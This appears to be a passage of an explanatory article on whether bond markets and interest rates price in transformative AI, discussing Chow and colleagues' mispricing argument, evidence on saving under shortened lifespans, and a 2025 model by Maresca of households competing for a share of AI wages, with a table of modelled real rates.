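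Chow and colleagues argue that investors have a strong reason to find out whether interest rates misprice the effects of AI. If rates do, they estimate, investors could gain $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. They also point out that rates can rise even if ordinary households don't look ahead, as long as professional investors do.

But that money would be difficult to collect. Suppose an investor sells short a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity. If the real rate rises by 1 percentage point, the bond loses about 26 per cent of its price and the investor profits. If the rate falls by 1 point before it rises, perhaps because of a recession, the bond gains 35 per cent and the investor may have to close the bet at a loss. Treasury yields also move for so many reasons that an investor could be right about AI and still lose money.

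The bet also makes sense only if other investors change their minds before extinction or abundance, since money would be of little use after either. Chow and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger if people see transformative AI coming several years ahead than if it arrives suddenly.

Some critics doubt that fear of extinction would make people save less, since people might still plan for survival because their plans only matter if they survive. Chow and colleagues, who argue that it would reduce saving, cite evidence on individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in a future they may not live to see, but patients who expect to die can still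 save for their children. Extinction would remove that reason too, so its effect on saving could be larger if people believed in it.

People might also save more before AI arrives, to own a larger part of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this behaviour. In this model, transformative AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. Because the total is fixed, one household can gain a larger share only at the expense of others.

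Interest rates do not fall here, as they normally would when people save more, because only capital, such as machines and buildings, earns its owner a share of the AI's wages. Bonds therefore have to pay much more interest before anyone will hold them instead. Every household saves more to get a larger share than the others, but since they all do the same, nobody's share grows.

The table gives real interest rates in the model's first year when households believe one of two forecasts of AI's arrival. One is based on the views of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, and the other is from Metaculus. In both cases, growth after AI arrives is 30 per cent a year.

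| Forecast | How households share the AI's wages | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The size of these effects is unrealistic. In the version with competition, households at first save about 80 per cent of national income, which Maresca admits is extreme. They also all start with the same wealth and beliefs. When Maresca later let households differ in what they owned, expected AI could lower interest rates instead. The direction of the effect therefore depends on who owns the AI and who holds the bonds, which bond yields alone don't show.

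Even without competition for the AI's wages, the lowest 30-year rate in the table is about twice the actual March 2026 rate of 2.75 per cent. If the 2025 model is roughly right, bond investors believed neither forecast. If the 2026 model is closer to the truth, they could have believed one of the forecasts and still accepted that rate.
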